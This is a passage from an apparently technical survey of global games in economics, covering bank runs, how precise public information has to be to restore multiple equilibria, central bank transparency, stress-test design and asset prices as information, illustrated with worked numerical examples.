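The simplified bank-run model has strategic complementarities throughout, but a more realistic model does not. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, start from Diamond and Dybvig's full model. Each depositor puts in 1, which the bank invests in a project. The project returns 1 if the bank liquidates it early. If the bank holds it to maturity, it returns R with probability p(θ) and otherwise nothing. Depositors don't yet know whether they will need their money early, so the bank insures them by promising more than 1 to anyone who withdraws early.

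Suppose the bank promises 1.25, so that it runs out of money once 80% of depositors withdraw, and those who wait get nothing. At exactly 80%, everyone who runs receives 1.25. If all depositors run, each has only an 80% chance of being paid, while waiting still pays nothing. The advantage of running is a fifth smaller when everyone runs than when 80% do.

This breaks the usual proof, which relies on running becoming more attractive with each additional withdrawal. Goldstein and Pauzner found that a weaker property, which they call one-sided strategic complementarities, is enough if the errors are uniformly distributed. As long as waiting is better than running, each additional withdrawal makes waiting less attractive. The better choice therefore switches from waiting to running only once as withdrawals increase.

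Their proof has two parts. The first part covers only equilibria in which every patient depositor runs if her signal is below a common cutoff, and shows that there is exactly one. A depositor whose signal is at the cutoff thinks a range of states is possible. Running is better in the lower states and waiting is better in the upper ones, and on average she is indifferent. A depositor with a slightly lower signal rules out some of the upper states and thinks some even lower states are possible, in which everyone runs. She therefore strictly prefers to run, and by the same reasoning a depositor with a higher signal prefers to wait.

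The second part rules out equilibria in which depositors run at some signals, wait at higher ones and run again at still higher ones. In such an equilibrium, depositors would have to be indifferent both at the highest signal at which anyone is willing to run and at the next signal below it at which anyone is willing to wait. Goldstein and Pauzner compare the states and the numbers of withdrawals that depositors expect at these two signals, and show that waiting would have to be more attractive at the higher one. Depositors therefore can't be indifferent at both, so no such equilibrium exists.

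Jean-Charles Rochet and Xavier Vives avoided the problem in another way. In their model, fund managers decide whether to withdraw on behalf of investors, and the managers' objectives restore full complementarities. Goldstein and Pauzner keep the depositors' own payoffs, but they prove only that there is one equilibrium, not that elimination leaves one strategy. They also need a range of very good states in which nobody runs, which a bank doesn't naturally have, so they assume that in such states the project pays R even if the bank liquidates it early. Alternatively, a rich outsider might buy the bank, although they concede that this is less plausible if the "bank" stands for the whole world economy.

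Because the equilibrium is unique, Goldstein and Pauzner can calculate how the probability of a run depends on the bank's promise. If the bank promises 1, depositors run only when liquidating the project is efficient. A higher promise raises the critical state, so some runs are panics, in which depositors withdraw only because they expect others to.

Insurance is still worth offering if the range of states in which liquidation is efficient is not too large. Raising the promise slightly above 1 brings a clear benefit, because depositors who need cash early would otherwise receive much less than those who can wait. It also causes extra runs, but at first these occur in states where liquidation does almost no harm. As the promise rises further, runs do more harm, so the best promise is lower than the one Diamond and Dybvig derived by assuming no runs.

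Diamond and Dybvig's model could not produce this trade-off, because it gives no probability for a run. Later researchers have used the same approach to study regulation. In *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, depositors get private signals about how much the bank's loans would fetch if it called them in early. They run if their signals fall below a threshold, which depends on the bank's balance sheet and profitability as well as on what the bank promises them.

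## How much public information brings several equilibria back?

In the models so far, people have relied almost entirely on their private signals. Real traders and depositors also read the same official statistics and news reports, and each knows that the others read them. If this public information is accurate enough compared with the private signals, a global game has several equilibria again. This can happen even when the private signals are more accurate than the public information.

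### Adding a public signal

Suppose Ann and Bob play the investment game with the same private signals, x, as before, but both also see a public signal, y, which equals θ plus an independent normal error with standard deviation τ (tau). Morris and Shin use an equivalent setup in their survey, where the players share a prior belief that θ is normally distributed around y with standard deviation τ, instead of seeing a public signal.

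Ann's best estimate of θ is a weighted average of the two signals,

(σ²y + τ²x)/(σ² + τ²).

With σ = 0.2 and τ = 0.3, the public signal gets 31% of the weight and her private signal gets 69%.

Ann also learns something about Bob's signal from the public signal. If y is 0.4 and her private signal is 0.6, she estimates θ at about 0.54. Bob's private signal is centred on θ, so she expects it to be about 0.54 too, which is below her own. She now puts the chance that his signal is lower than hers at 59%, compared with 50% without the public signal.

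### The cutoff equation

Suppose both players invest when their estimate of θ is above a cutoff κ. A player whose estimate is exactly κ must have the private signal

κ + (σ²/τ²)(κ − y).

If y is below κ, this signal is above κ, because it has to make up for the disappointing public news.

Now suppose Ann's estimate is exactly κ. She expects Bob's private signal to be κ too, with a variance of (σ⁴ + 2σ²τ²)/(σ² + τ²). This variance combines her remaining uncertainty about θ with the error in Bob's signal. Bob stays out if his signal is below the one given above. Dividing the distance between that signal and κ by the standard deviation gives the probability that he stays out, Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where

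γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

Investing is worth κ to Ann, minus the probability that Bob stays out. She is therefore indifferent when

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)).

The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly a player at the cutoff becomes confident about the other's choice as the cutoff moves away from y. When γ is 0, the player always thinks the other is 50% likely to stay out, and the cutoff is 1/2 as before. The equation also holds for a continuum of players, because the share that a player expects to stay out equals the probability that any one of them does. In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria*, Morris and Shin derive the equation for bank depositors, with the bank's average return in place of y.

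### Why the limit is 2π

Write v(κ) = κ − Φ(√γ(κ − y)) for the expected gain from investing at the cutoff. It is negative when κ is 0 and positive when κ is 1, so it equals zero at least once in between. Its slope is

1 − √γ φ(√γ(κ − y)),

where φ is the height of the bell curve, which is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

If γ is at most 2π, the slope is never negative and is zero at one point at most, so the gain keeps rising and equals zero at only one κ. Only one strategy then survives elimination from both ends, as in the game without public information.

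If γ is above 2π, take y = 1/2. By symmetry, κ = 1/2 is a solution, but the gain is now falling there, so it is positive just below 1/2. The gain is negative at 0, so it equals zero somewhere between 0 and 1/2. The same argument gives another solution between 1/2 and 1, so the game has at least three equilibria. The game therefore has a single equilibrium for every y exactly when γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28.

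If the cutoff rises slightly, the project is better by the same amount for a player whose estimate equals the cutoff, but the other player is more likely to have a lower estimate and stay out. Several equilibria are possible when the second effect can outweigh the first.

The table gives the cutoffs for two levels of private noise, both with τ = 0.3.

| Public signal y | σ = 0.2 (γ ≈ 2.9) | σ = 0.3 (γ ≈ 7.4) |
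|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24, 0.50 or 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

With σ = 0.3, there are several equilibria only if y is between about 0.492 and 0.508. Outside that range there is one equilibrium, although a small change in y moves it a long way. More accurate public information widens the range. With τ = 0.1 and the same σ, it runs from about 0.09 to 0.91.

The extra equilibria exist because the public signal creates common p-belief, which private signals alone cannot create for any p above 1/2. Take σ = 0.3, τ = 0.3 and y = 0.5. A player whose estimate is 0.24 assigns a 76% chance to the other's estimate being higher, and a player with a higher estimate assigns an even greater chance to the other's being above 0.24. So whenever both estimates are at least 0.24, both players assign that event a probability of at least 76%, which makes it 0.76-evident. A player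 with an estimate of 0.24 needs a 76% chance that the other will invest, and has that chance if both players invest whenever their estimates are at least 0.24.

### Why private noise must shrink faster than public noise

The fraction (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) in the formula for γ is between 1/2 and 1, so there is only one equilibrium if σ is below about 2.5τ², and there are several for some values of y if σ is above about 3.5τ². Because these bounds are proportional to τ², σ has to shrink faster than τ to keep a single equilibrium as the public signal becomes more accurate.

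| Public noise τ | Largest σ with one equilibrium for every y | τ divided by this σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.00035 | 28 |

If τ is 0.1 and σ is 0.05, for example, the private signals are twice as accurate as the public one, but some values of y still give several equilibria. Making both kinds of information more accurate in the same proportion can also bring several equilibria back. Halving σ from 0.2 to 0.1 and τ from 0.3 to 0.15 raises γ from 2.9 to 11.7.

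The square comes from the beliefs of a player at the cutoff. Because of the public signal, this player expects the other's private signal to differ from their own by (σ²/τ²)(κ − y). How much this shifts the player's beliefs about who has the higher signal depends on the spread of the signals, which is proportional to σ when private noise is small. Dividing the expected difference by this spread gives a ratio proportional to σ/τ². The player thinks the other's signal is about equally likely to be higher or lower only if σ/τ² is small.

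The result therefore depends on which kind of noise vanishes first. If σ goes to 0 while τ stays fixed, γ goes to 0 and the only cutoff approaches 1/2. If τ goes to 0 while σ stays fixed, γ grows without limit. For any y between 0 and 1, the cutoffs then approach 0, y and 1, which correspond to the three equilibria under common knowledge. Players invest if the cutoff is near 0 and stay out if it is near 1. If it is near y, a share of about 1 − y invests, as in the mixed equilibrium.

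Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, found how quickly the public signal must become precise to bring several equilibria back when both signals become exact together. The set of equilibria converges to the one under common knowledge if the variance of the public signal, τ², shrinks faster than the standard deviation of the private signal, σ. The same condition determines whether common p-belief converges to common knowledge.

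An earlier discussion-paper version concluded that Morris and Shin's 1998 critique of multiple equilibria was not robust, as long as some valuable public information exists. That is right if public and private information improve at the same rate, but not if public information has a fixed degree of error while private signals become nearly exact. Knowing that noise is "small" is not enough to tell which case applies to a real market. We would need to know both σ and τ relative to the width of the range of states in which either action could be best, which is 1 in the investment game.

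A public signal must also be informative about θ to bring back several equilibria. A sunspot carries no information about θ, so it is like a public signal with infinite τ, which makes γ zero. This agrees with Heinemann and Illing's finding that sunspots can't restore several equilibria. But they also show that once several equilibria exist for other reasons, it is easy to construct one in which a sunspot determines what everyone does.

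Morris and Shin extend the uniqueness condition to other payoffs. Suppose the gain from investing rises by at most K for each unit of participation, and by at least ε for each unit of θ. There is then only one equilibrium if

σ/τ² < √(2π) × ε/K.

If other people's actions matter twice as much, private signals must be twice as accurate to guarantee a single equilibrium.

All these conditions assume private signals about a single number. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Endogenous Public Signals and Coordination*, argue that if people's private information has several dimensions, a one-dimensional public signal will not usually create approximate common knowledge. Market prices can be an exception (see "What happens when prices, policies and past attacks reveal information?").

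### Public and private information in a currency attack

*Private and Public Information in Self-fulfilling Currency Crises* (Metz 2002) studies the same question in the basic regime-change game. Attacking the currency costs t and yields D, instead of 1, if the peg falls. The central bank publishes a signal y, whose accuracy it must choose before it learns θ.

The equations are simplest when t is half of D. A speculator at the cutoff then needs a 50% chance of success, so their estimate of θ must equal the critical state θ*. As in the investment game, this requires a private signal of θ* + (σ²/τ²)(θ* − y). At the critical state, the share of speculators with lower signals must also equal θ*, since that is the share needed to break the peg. Together these conditions give

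θ* = Φ((σ/τ²)(θ* − y)).

This is the earlier cutoff equation with σ/τ² in place of √γ, so it has only one solution for each y if σ/τ² is at most √(2π). Other values of t add a constant inside the brackets but do not change this bound.

Metz then asks how the accuracy of each signal affects the critical state θ* when there is only one equilibrium. The peg falls in more states when θ* is higher.

| Private noise σ | Public noise τ | θ* after bad news (y = 0.4) | θ* after good news (y = 0.6) |
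|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In these examples, more accurate private signals make a crisis less likely after bad public news and more likely after good news. Speculators rely less on y, which moves θ* toward 0.5, its value without a public signal. More accurate public information has the opposite effect. Metz finds the same pattern for other values of t, except in a narrow range of y where more accurate private information and more accurate public information move θ* in the same direction.

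We therefore can't say whether better information makes crises more or less likely without knowing who receives it and what it says. (For whether a central bank should publish it, see "Should an authority tell the public what it knows?".)

### The publicity multiplier

Public news changes both a player's estimate of θ and what the player expects the others to do. Morris and Shin compare these two effects by asking how much a player's private signal would have to change to offset a change in y. The publicity multiplier is this amount divided by the amount that would be needed if only the estimate of θ mattered.

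When σ = 0.2, τ = 0.3 and y = 0.5, both players invest at private signals above 0.5. Suppose y rises by 0.01. If Bob's cutoff stayed the same, Ann would lower hers by σ²/τ² times 0.01, or about 0.0044, to keep her estimate at the cutoff unchanged. But Bob lowers his cutoff too, which makes investing more attractive to Ann, so she lowers hers by a further 87% of 0.0044. Bob does the same, and each later adjustment is 87% of the one before. Each player's adjustments add up to about 0.035, 8 times the original 0.0044.

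We can also get this result by differentiating the cutoff equation. The multiplier is

[1 + (τ²/σ²)√γ φ]/[1 − √γ φ],

where φ is the height of the bell curve at √γ(κ − y). For given σ and τ, it is largest when y is 1/2. With y = 0.3 in the same example, it falls from 8 to about 3.9. At y = 1/2, it grows without limit as γ approaches 2π, where a second equilibrium is about to appear.

Morris and Shin write that the multiplier becomes very small when private signals are very accurate. Their own formula contradicts this.

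| Private noise σ (τ = 0.3, y = 0.5) | Change in cutoff signal per unit of y | Publicity multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | −0.64 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | −0.22 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | −0.034 | 30 |

As private signals become exact, the response to public news vanishes, but the multiplier eventually rises. The direct effect of y, through a player's own estimate of θ, shrinks in proportion to σ². The effect through expectations about the other player shrinks only in proportion to σ, so this indirect effect accounts for a growing share of the total response.

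Szkup (2020), in *Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change*, proves the same point for a general class of regime-change games. The multiplier equals 1/(1 − s), where s is the amount by which a player's best cutoff changes when everyone else's rises by one unit. As private signals become exact, s approaches 1 and the multiplier goes to infinity, but the total response to public news goes to zero. Szkup agrees with Morris and Shin that public news matters most when it is accurate, but attributes this to the news's direct effect on people's estimates.

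Szkup also shows that a change in the cost of attacking or in a central bank's reserves affects the critical state through the same chain of adjustments as public news, with the same multiplier. When private noise vanishes, the whole effect comes from changes in what people expect each other to do, as it did with reserves in the currency example.

Morris and Shin use the multiplier to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to announcements by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A conference call with hundreds of traders should move a market more than the same briefing given to each trader separately, because each trader also learns what the others have heard. They also give the example of a city that subsidises a football stadium in a run-down district, hoping that a well-publicised project will convince private firms that others will invest there too. They describe the evidence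 for such effects as anecdotal, but Michael Chwe's study of television advertising tests the idea indirectly (see "Do people and markets behave as the theory predicts?").

In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria*, Morris and Shin propose a more direct test. An economist who later learns the true state of the fundamentals can check whether the public signals available at the time still help to explain what people did. Morris and Shin predict that these signals will have a disproportionate effect. It is hard to decide what would be proportionate, because people who don't know θ exactly would give some weight to y even if they didn't care what anyone else did. In the example with σ = 0.2, this alone would lower the cutoff signal by 0.44 for each unit of y, compared with 3.5 when coordination matters. The economist therefore needs a measure of how accurate the public and private signals were, not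 just evidence that public news had an effect.

### News that hardly changes anyone's estimate

Public news can change what people do even if it adds almost nothing to what they know about θ. Suppose σ is 0.02 and τ is 0.1, so the public signal gets less than 4% of the weight in each player's estimate. Ann's private signal is 0.6. If y is 0.5, she estimates θ at 0.596, and since the cutoff is 0.5, she invests. If y is 0.4, her estimate falls only slightly, to 0.592, but the cutoff rises to about 0.63, so she stays out.

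Ann's signal is above the public one, so it is probably too high, and Bob's is probably lower than hers. With y at 0.4, she puts the chance of this at 61%. Bob reasons the same way about her. The public signal therefore makes both of them more cautious, although each almost ignores it when estimating θ.

Morris and Shin show that this effect can survive when both signals become exact. They let σ and τ go to 0 while σ²/τ⁴ approaches a constant c, which is below 4π so that only one equilibrium exists. The weight on the public signal then goes to 0, but γ approaches c/2, and the cutoff solves

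κ = Φ(√(c/2) × (κ − y)).

For c = 1 and y = 1/3, a 2001 draft of their survey gives a cutoff of 0.7, but the formula gives about 0.565. A cutoff of 0.7 would require c to be about 4, and with c = 12 the cutoff would be about 0.93.

The example still overstates how often the public signal would change the outcome. When τ is tiny and y is 1/3, θ is almost certainly very close to 1/3, so the players would stay out whether the cutoff was 0.5 or 0.565. The difference affects their choices only when y is within a few τ of 1/2. In the example with τ = 0.1 and y = 0.4, θ has about a 15% chance of falling between 0.5 and the higher cutoff, where the players stay out but would have invested without the bad news.

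## Should an authority tell the public what it knows?

Few people dispute that a central bank should account for its decisions. The narrower debate, as *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (2005) notes, is whether it should also publish its forecasts. Metz's results do not settle this, because the effect of more accurate public news on a currency crisis depends on the content of the news. Some economists have therefore asked whether more accurate public news makes people better off on average. Others have asked what an authority should reveal if it fears a run.

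### Why people can rely too much on public news

In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) study a continuum of people who each choose a number, a. Each person wants to be close both to the state θ and to what the others choose. Person i's payoff is

−(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄).

Here Lᵢ is the average squared distance between i's choice and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over the population. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on coordination. People gain by being closer to the crowd than the average person is, and lose by being farther away. These gains and losses cancel out across the population, so welfare depends only on how close people's choices are to θ.

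Each person's best choice is 1 − r times their estimate of θ plus r times the average choice they expect. As before, everyone sees a public signal y and a private signal x. Write α for the precision of the public signal, which is 1/τ², and β for the precision of each private signal, which is 1/σ². In equilibrium, each person chooses

a = [αy + (1 − r)βx]/[α + (1 − r)β].

This is the only equilibrium however accurate the signals are, so the condition on γ from the investment game does not apply here. The best estimate of θ is (αy + βx)/(α + β). Because the equilibrium formula multiplies β by 1 − r, people give the public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies.

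Suppose r = 3/4, β = 1 and α = 1/8. The public signal is 0 and Ann's private signal is 0.9. She estimates θ at 0.8, but she expects the others' average estimate to be only 0.71, because they have seen the public signal too. She expects their average guess about that average to be 0.63, and each further step of this reasoning gives a figure closer to 0. Weighing all these steps, she chooses 0.6.

Ann's choice is rational, but when everyone makes the same adjustment, any error in the public signal moves them all. The average squared distance from θ is

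[α + (1 − r)²β]/[α + (1 − r)β]².

A small improvement in public information increases this distance, and so lowers welfare, exactly when

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

This can happen only if r is above 1/2. The table shows the case r = 3/4, β = 1.

| Precision of public signal α | Weight people give it | Weight in the best estimate of θ | Average squared distance from θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
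| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 0.22 |

At α = 1/8, the distance would be 0.89 if people chose their best estimates. More accurate private signals always raise welfare in this model. More accurate public information also raises welfare when people have no private signals.

Morris and Shin concluded that if private investors are already well informed, an authority should publish only very precise information. An authority that can choose any precision up to some limit should publish either nothing or the most precise information it can. They also mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because the noise in the monthly ones was thought to make financial markets too volatile.

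### How inaccurate does public news have to be?

In a comment with the same title, Svensson (2006) accepted the mathematics but argued that the result favours transparency. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 3/4. More accurate public news can therefore do harm only if the variance of its error is more than eight times that of a private signal. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private investor does, and Svensson cited research by Christina and David Romer showing that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

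Svensson also found that publishing a signal is better than publishing nothing whenever α is above (2r − 1)β. This threshold is always below β, so a public signal that is as accurate as a private one is worth having. He added that some public information always exists, so having none is not a realistic alternative.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in their reply, but pointed out that the threshold for publishing can be high when r is close to 1. If r is 0.95, publishing raises welfare only if the public signal is at least 90% as precise as a private one. If it is only half as precise, improving it would raise welfare, but withholding it would be better still. Svensson's factor of eight applies to small improvements in existing public news, not to the decision whether to publish.

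The reply also questioned the assumption that errors in public and private signals are independent. A central bank may share a mistaken conventional wisdom with the people it informs. In its example, r is 1/2 and each of two people sees θ + z/2 plus an individual error, where z is their shared mistake. The bank has two signals. The first, θ + ωz, contains the same mistake, and the second has an independent error. The bank can publish its best estimate from both signals or only the second signal.

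If ω is 1, publishing the best estimate gives an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the less accurate but independent signal. Svensson considered ω = 1/2 a more sensible benchmark, because the bank might average what private individuals know. At that value, the best estimate gives an error of 0.20. The two policies are about equally good when ω is 0.8, so which one is better depends on how far the bank shares the public's mistakes.

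Central banks also act on the economy directly. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, add such action to the model and find that it considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's case against disclosure.

### Is coordination worth as much to society as to individuals?

Morris and Shin's result also depends on their assumption that coordination has no value to society. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) analyses a broader class of economies in which this need not be true. It compares how strongly people respond to the average action they expect with how strongly they should respond to maximise social welfare. In Morris and Shin's model, the actual response is r and the socially optimal response is 0.

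Now suppose that a firm investing k earns

[(1 − b)θ + bK]k − k²/2,

where K is average investment and b is between 0 and 1/2. A firm invests more when it expects others to, because their investment makes its own more productive. Its best choice is (1 − b) times its estimate of θ plus b times the K it expects. But its investment also raises the other firms' returns, which it ignores. Taking this into account would double its response to K, from b to 2b. These firms coordinate too little and therefore give public news too little weight.

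An earlier version of the paper, *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (2005), distinguishes the accuracy of people's forecasts from their commonality, which is how much of the forecast error everyone shares. An authority can change commonality without changing accuracy, for example by wording an announcement so that everyone interprets it the same way. In economies with investment spillovers like the one above, welfare rises with both accuracy and commonality.

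In a competitive market where firms want to produce less when others produce more, welfare rises as firms' information becomes more accurate but falls as more of it is common to all of them. Angeletos and Pavan suggest that this may justify some deliberate ambiguity from central banks. If booms and slumps would be largely inefficient even with full information, both more accurate and more common information can do harm. The value of an announcement therefore depends on why people want to coordinate, and a central bank can't infer that value from a strong market reaction alone.

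### A stress test that prevents runs

In a bank run or a currency attack, an authority wants to prevent a specific outcome. Goldstein and Huang (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, consider a policymaker who commits in advance to abandon any regime whose fundamentals are below some level. If the policymaker doesn't abandon the regime, people know it is at least that strong and are less likely to attack. Abandoning the weakest regimes increases the overall chance of survival.

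*Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) lets the authority choose any rule for what it announces. Investors also have private signals, and the authority assumes they will respond in the worst way consistent with iterated elimination. The main application is a stress test, in which a regulator examines a bank and publishes the result.

Suppose a bank of strength θ survives only if more than a share 1 − θ of investors put money in. An investor gains 0.4 if the bank survives and loses 0.6 if it defaults, so she invests if she thinks survival is more than 60% likely. At first, θ is equally likely to take any value in a wide range, and private signals are accurate to within 0.1. Without a test, banks default if θ is 0.6 or less.

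The regulator can save some of these banks by announcing in advance that it will pass a bank if θ is above 0.53 and fail it otherwise. To see why this works, suppose investors fear that a bank will default if its strength is t or less. For this fear to come true, they must invest only if their signals are above 1.2t − 0.1. The table shows what an investor whose signal is exactly 1.2t − 0.1 believes.

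| Feared default level t | Investor's signal | Chance of survival, no test | Chance of survival after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 60% | 63% |
| 0.58 | 0.596 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.56 | 0.572 | 56% | 79% |
| 0.54 | 0.548 | 54% | 92% |

Elimination starts from the highest signals, as in the investment game. Without a test, it lowers the feared level only to 0.6, where the investor at the cutoff is indifferent. After a pass, it continues:

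1. The investor at the cutoff can now rule out every θ up to 0.53.
2. At t = 0.6, she therefore sees a 63% chance of survival instead of 60%, so she invests and the feared level keeps falling.
3. The chance she sees stays above 60% at every lower level, so in the end everyone invests, whatever their signal.

An easier test might not help. If the pass mark were 0.45, an investor with a signal of 0.62 would learn nothing from a pass, because she already knows that θ is at least 0.52. The run on banks with strengths up to 0.6 could still happen. Any pass mark above 0.52 is enough to rule it out. In general, if investors need a survival chance of c and their signals are accurate to within σ, the lowest effective mark is just above c − 2σ(1 − c). With σ = 0.01, this is 0.592, so such a test saves few banks when investors are already well informed.

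| What the regulator publishes | Banks that default in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Nothing | θ up to 0.6 |
| Whether θ is above 0 | θ up to 0.6 |
| Whether θ is above 0.53 | θ up to 0.53 |
| The exact value of θ | θ up to 1 |

Publishing θ itself is the worst of these policies because it makes the bank's strength common knowledge, so a run is an equilibrium at every θ between 0 and 1. Heinemann and Illing doubt the advice on public announcements in Morris and Shin's 1998 paper for the same reason. A regulator who trusted investors to choose the better equilibrium would only need to announce whether θ was above 0.

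### What the best announcements have in common

Inostroza and Pavan prove that the regulator can always do at least as well with a policy that leads all investors to act alike. The regulator can add to any policy an announcement of whether the bank would have survived investors' worst response to that policy. If the bank would have survived, the announcement rules out only states in which investing would have lost money. The relative likelihood of the remaining states doesn't change, so anyone who would have invested before still does, and the others now invest too.

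After a pass, each investor can therefore predict what the others will do, but not their reasons. Some invest because their own signals show that the bank is safe, and others because they expect enough people to invest. The regulator needs to preserve this difference in beliefs, because without it the elimination could not start with the optimists and spread to the rest.

A simple pass or fail is enough if investors with higher signals remain more optimistic after any announcement, as they do with normal or uniform errors. However, the best rule may not use a single pass mark. In the example, the regulator could pass banks with θ above 0.521 and also those between 0.45 and 0.46, while failing those between 0.46 and 0.521. This saves more banks than the best single pass mark, 0.52, because the investor with a signal of 0.62 already knows that θ is not between 0.45 and 0.46, so passing those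 banks does not make her more cautious.

Few regulators could defend failing a bank while passing a weaker one. Inostroza and Pavan show that a single pass mark is best if private signals are noisy enough and the regulator cares sufficiently more about saving strong banks than weak ones. They also assume that the regulator can commit to its rule. Without commitment, a regulator faced with a bank at 0.5 would be tempted to announce a pass, but if investors expected this, a pass would reassure them less.

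### Telling different people different things

An authority that can send private messages can achieve much more. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) studies a designer who controls all the players' information and, like the regulator, expects the worst equilibrium.

Suppose Ann and Bob play the investment game with no private signals, and θ is 1.2 with probability 20% and 0.2 otherwise. The designer wants both to invest. With a public recommendation, each must be willing to invest even if the other doesn't, so θ must average at least 1 across the cases where the designer recommends investing. The designer can therefore recommend investing in only about 6% of the cases where θ is 0.2.

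With private messages, this rises to about 58%. The designer puts Ann and Bob in a random order that they don't see. Each must be willing to invest even if only those earlier in the order do, a condition the paper calls sequential obedience. Since each is equally likely to be first or second, investing is worth θ − 1/2 on average, so θ has to average only 1/2 for investing to be worthwhile. The designer can create these beliefs with a chain of messages like the one in the e-mail game, but this chain spreads investment instead of caution.

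For larger games, the paper adds up the players' gains as they switch to investing one after another. In the example, the first gains θ − 1 and the second gains θ, for a total of 2θ − 1. If this total doesn't depend on the order, and the players' payoffs are not too unequal, the best policy is to recommend investing in every state where the total is positive, plus as many states with negative totals as possible without making the average total across all these states negative.

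*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) finds a similar advantage in regime-change games, where the best policy is to tell some people the regime's true strength and others a slightly higher figure. Public signals are strictly worse. This policy works only if the authority can keep each message private, which a regulator that publishes its results cannot do.

The timing of disclosure can also help. In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) study a designer who stays silent as long as players choose the action she prefers, and releases inconclusive public information only if they start to abandon it. This rules out the worse equilibria. She doesn't need the regulator's power to commit, because she would still want to carry out the plan when the time came.

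### Propaganda

All these designers face people who understand how the announcements come about. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) instead assumes that citizens take their private signals of the regime's strength at face value. The regime can pay to shift those signals upwards, and an opposition leader can pay to shift them downwards. Some citizens, the partisans, attack whatever they see. If attacking costs half of what a successful attacker gains and nobody influences the signals, the regime falls at strengths up to 0.5 without partisans, and up to 0.6 if partisans make up 20% of the population.

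Neither side exerts any effort if the regime is so weak that it must fall or so strong that it must survive. The outcome at the tipping point is less clear. According to Lukyanov and Makhmudova's abstract, a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda, but in their explicit solution for an attack cost of 1/2, both sides exert equal, positive effort there. The assumption that citizens are naive also matters, because people who knew the size of the bias would subtract it from their signals. A government's actions can also reveal what it knows without any announcement, as in Lukyanov's *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025; see "What happens when prices, policies and past attacks reveal information?").

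## What happens when prices, policies and past attacks reveal information?

People learn from market prices, from what others do, from how an authority defends itself and from whether it has survived earlier attacks. Economists call this information endogenous because it depends on what the players know and do, whereas the public information discussed so far, such as statistics, news reports and official announcements, comes from outside the game. More accurate private signals can make endogenous information more accurate too, and this often brings back several equilibria.

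### Atkeson's objection

Andrew Atkeson raised the problem when he discussed Morris and Shin's *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria*. He imagined a crowd facing riot police. If enough people riot, they overwhelm the police and each rioter gets some loot. If too few do, the police arrest them. This is a regime-change game with the police as the status quo, and each person has a private signal of how strong the police are.

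Now suppose people can also see the price of an asset whose value depends on insurance claims for the damage, which will be larger if the crowd wins. If the price correctly predicts the outcome, everyone can tell who will win. Then either everyone riots or nobody does, and no one has a reason to act on a private signal. If the price does not predict the outcome, the modeller has to explain why trading has not combined the traders' information.

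Atkeson thought the original analysis might work well for real riots, because rioters are unlikely to look at asset prices before acting. But currency traders watch interest rates and option prices, and depositors can look up their bank's share price. He saw no obvious way to add prices to the model while preserving the differences in belief that produce a single equilibrium.

### How a price collects private signals

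Angeletos and Werning took up the problem in *Crises and Prices* (2006). They cite Argentina, where the peso's forward price and the level of bank deposits deteriorated throughout 2001, before the government devalued and defaulted. The news media reported both indicators, and people making important decisions followed them closely.

The model has two stages. People first trade an asset that will pay θ. They then see its price, p, and play the basic regime-change game, in which attacking costs t. Nobody observes the asset's supply, which is random with standard deviation q. A low price can therefore reflect either a low θ or a high supply, so the price never makes θ common knowledge.

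Each trader has a private signal x with normal errors of standard deviation σ. Suppose that the price is itself a normal signal of θ, with standard deviation τ. The trader's estimate of θ then exceeds the price by

(x − p) × τ²/(σ² + τ²),

and the variance of that estimate is σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²). With the standard utility function that Angeletos and Werning use, a trader buys an amount equal to the expected profit divided by the variance times ρ (rho), which measures risk aversion. This amount is

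(x − p)/(ρσ²).

Private errors average out across traders, so total demand is (θ − p)/(ρσ²). Write supply as qε, where ε is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting demand equal to supply gives

p = θ − ρqσ²ε.

The price is therefore a normal signal of θ, as we supposed, and its noise is

τ = ρqσ².

If σ halves, traders respond four times as strongly to a given gap between their signal and the price. A random change in supply then moves the price only a quarter as much, so τ falls to a quarter of its old value. That is too fast for a single equilibrium to survive. The regime-change game has one equilibrium for every public signal only if σ/τ² is at most √(2π), or about 2.5, so when σ halves, τ may fall only by a factor of √2. Substituting the price's noise into this condition shows that several equilibria exist when

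ρ²q²σ³ < 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4.

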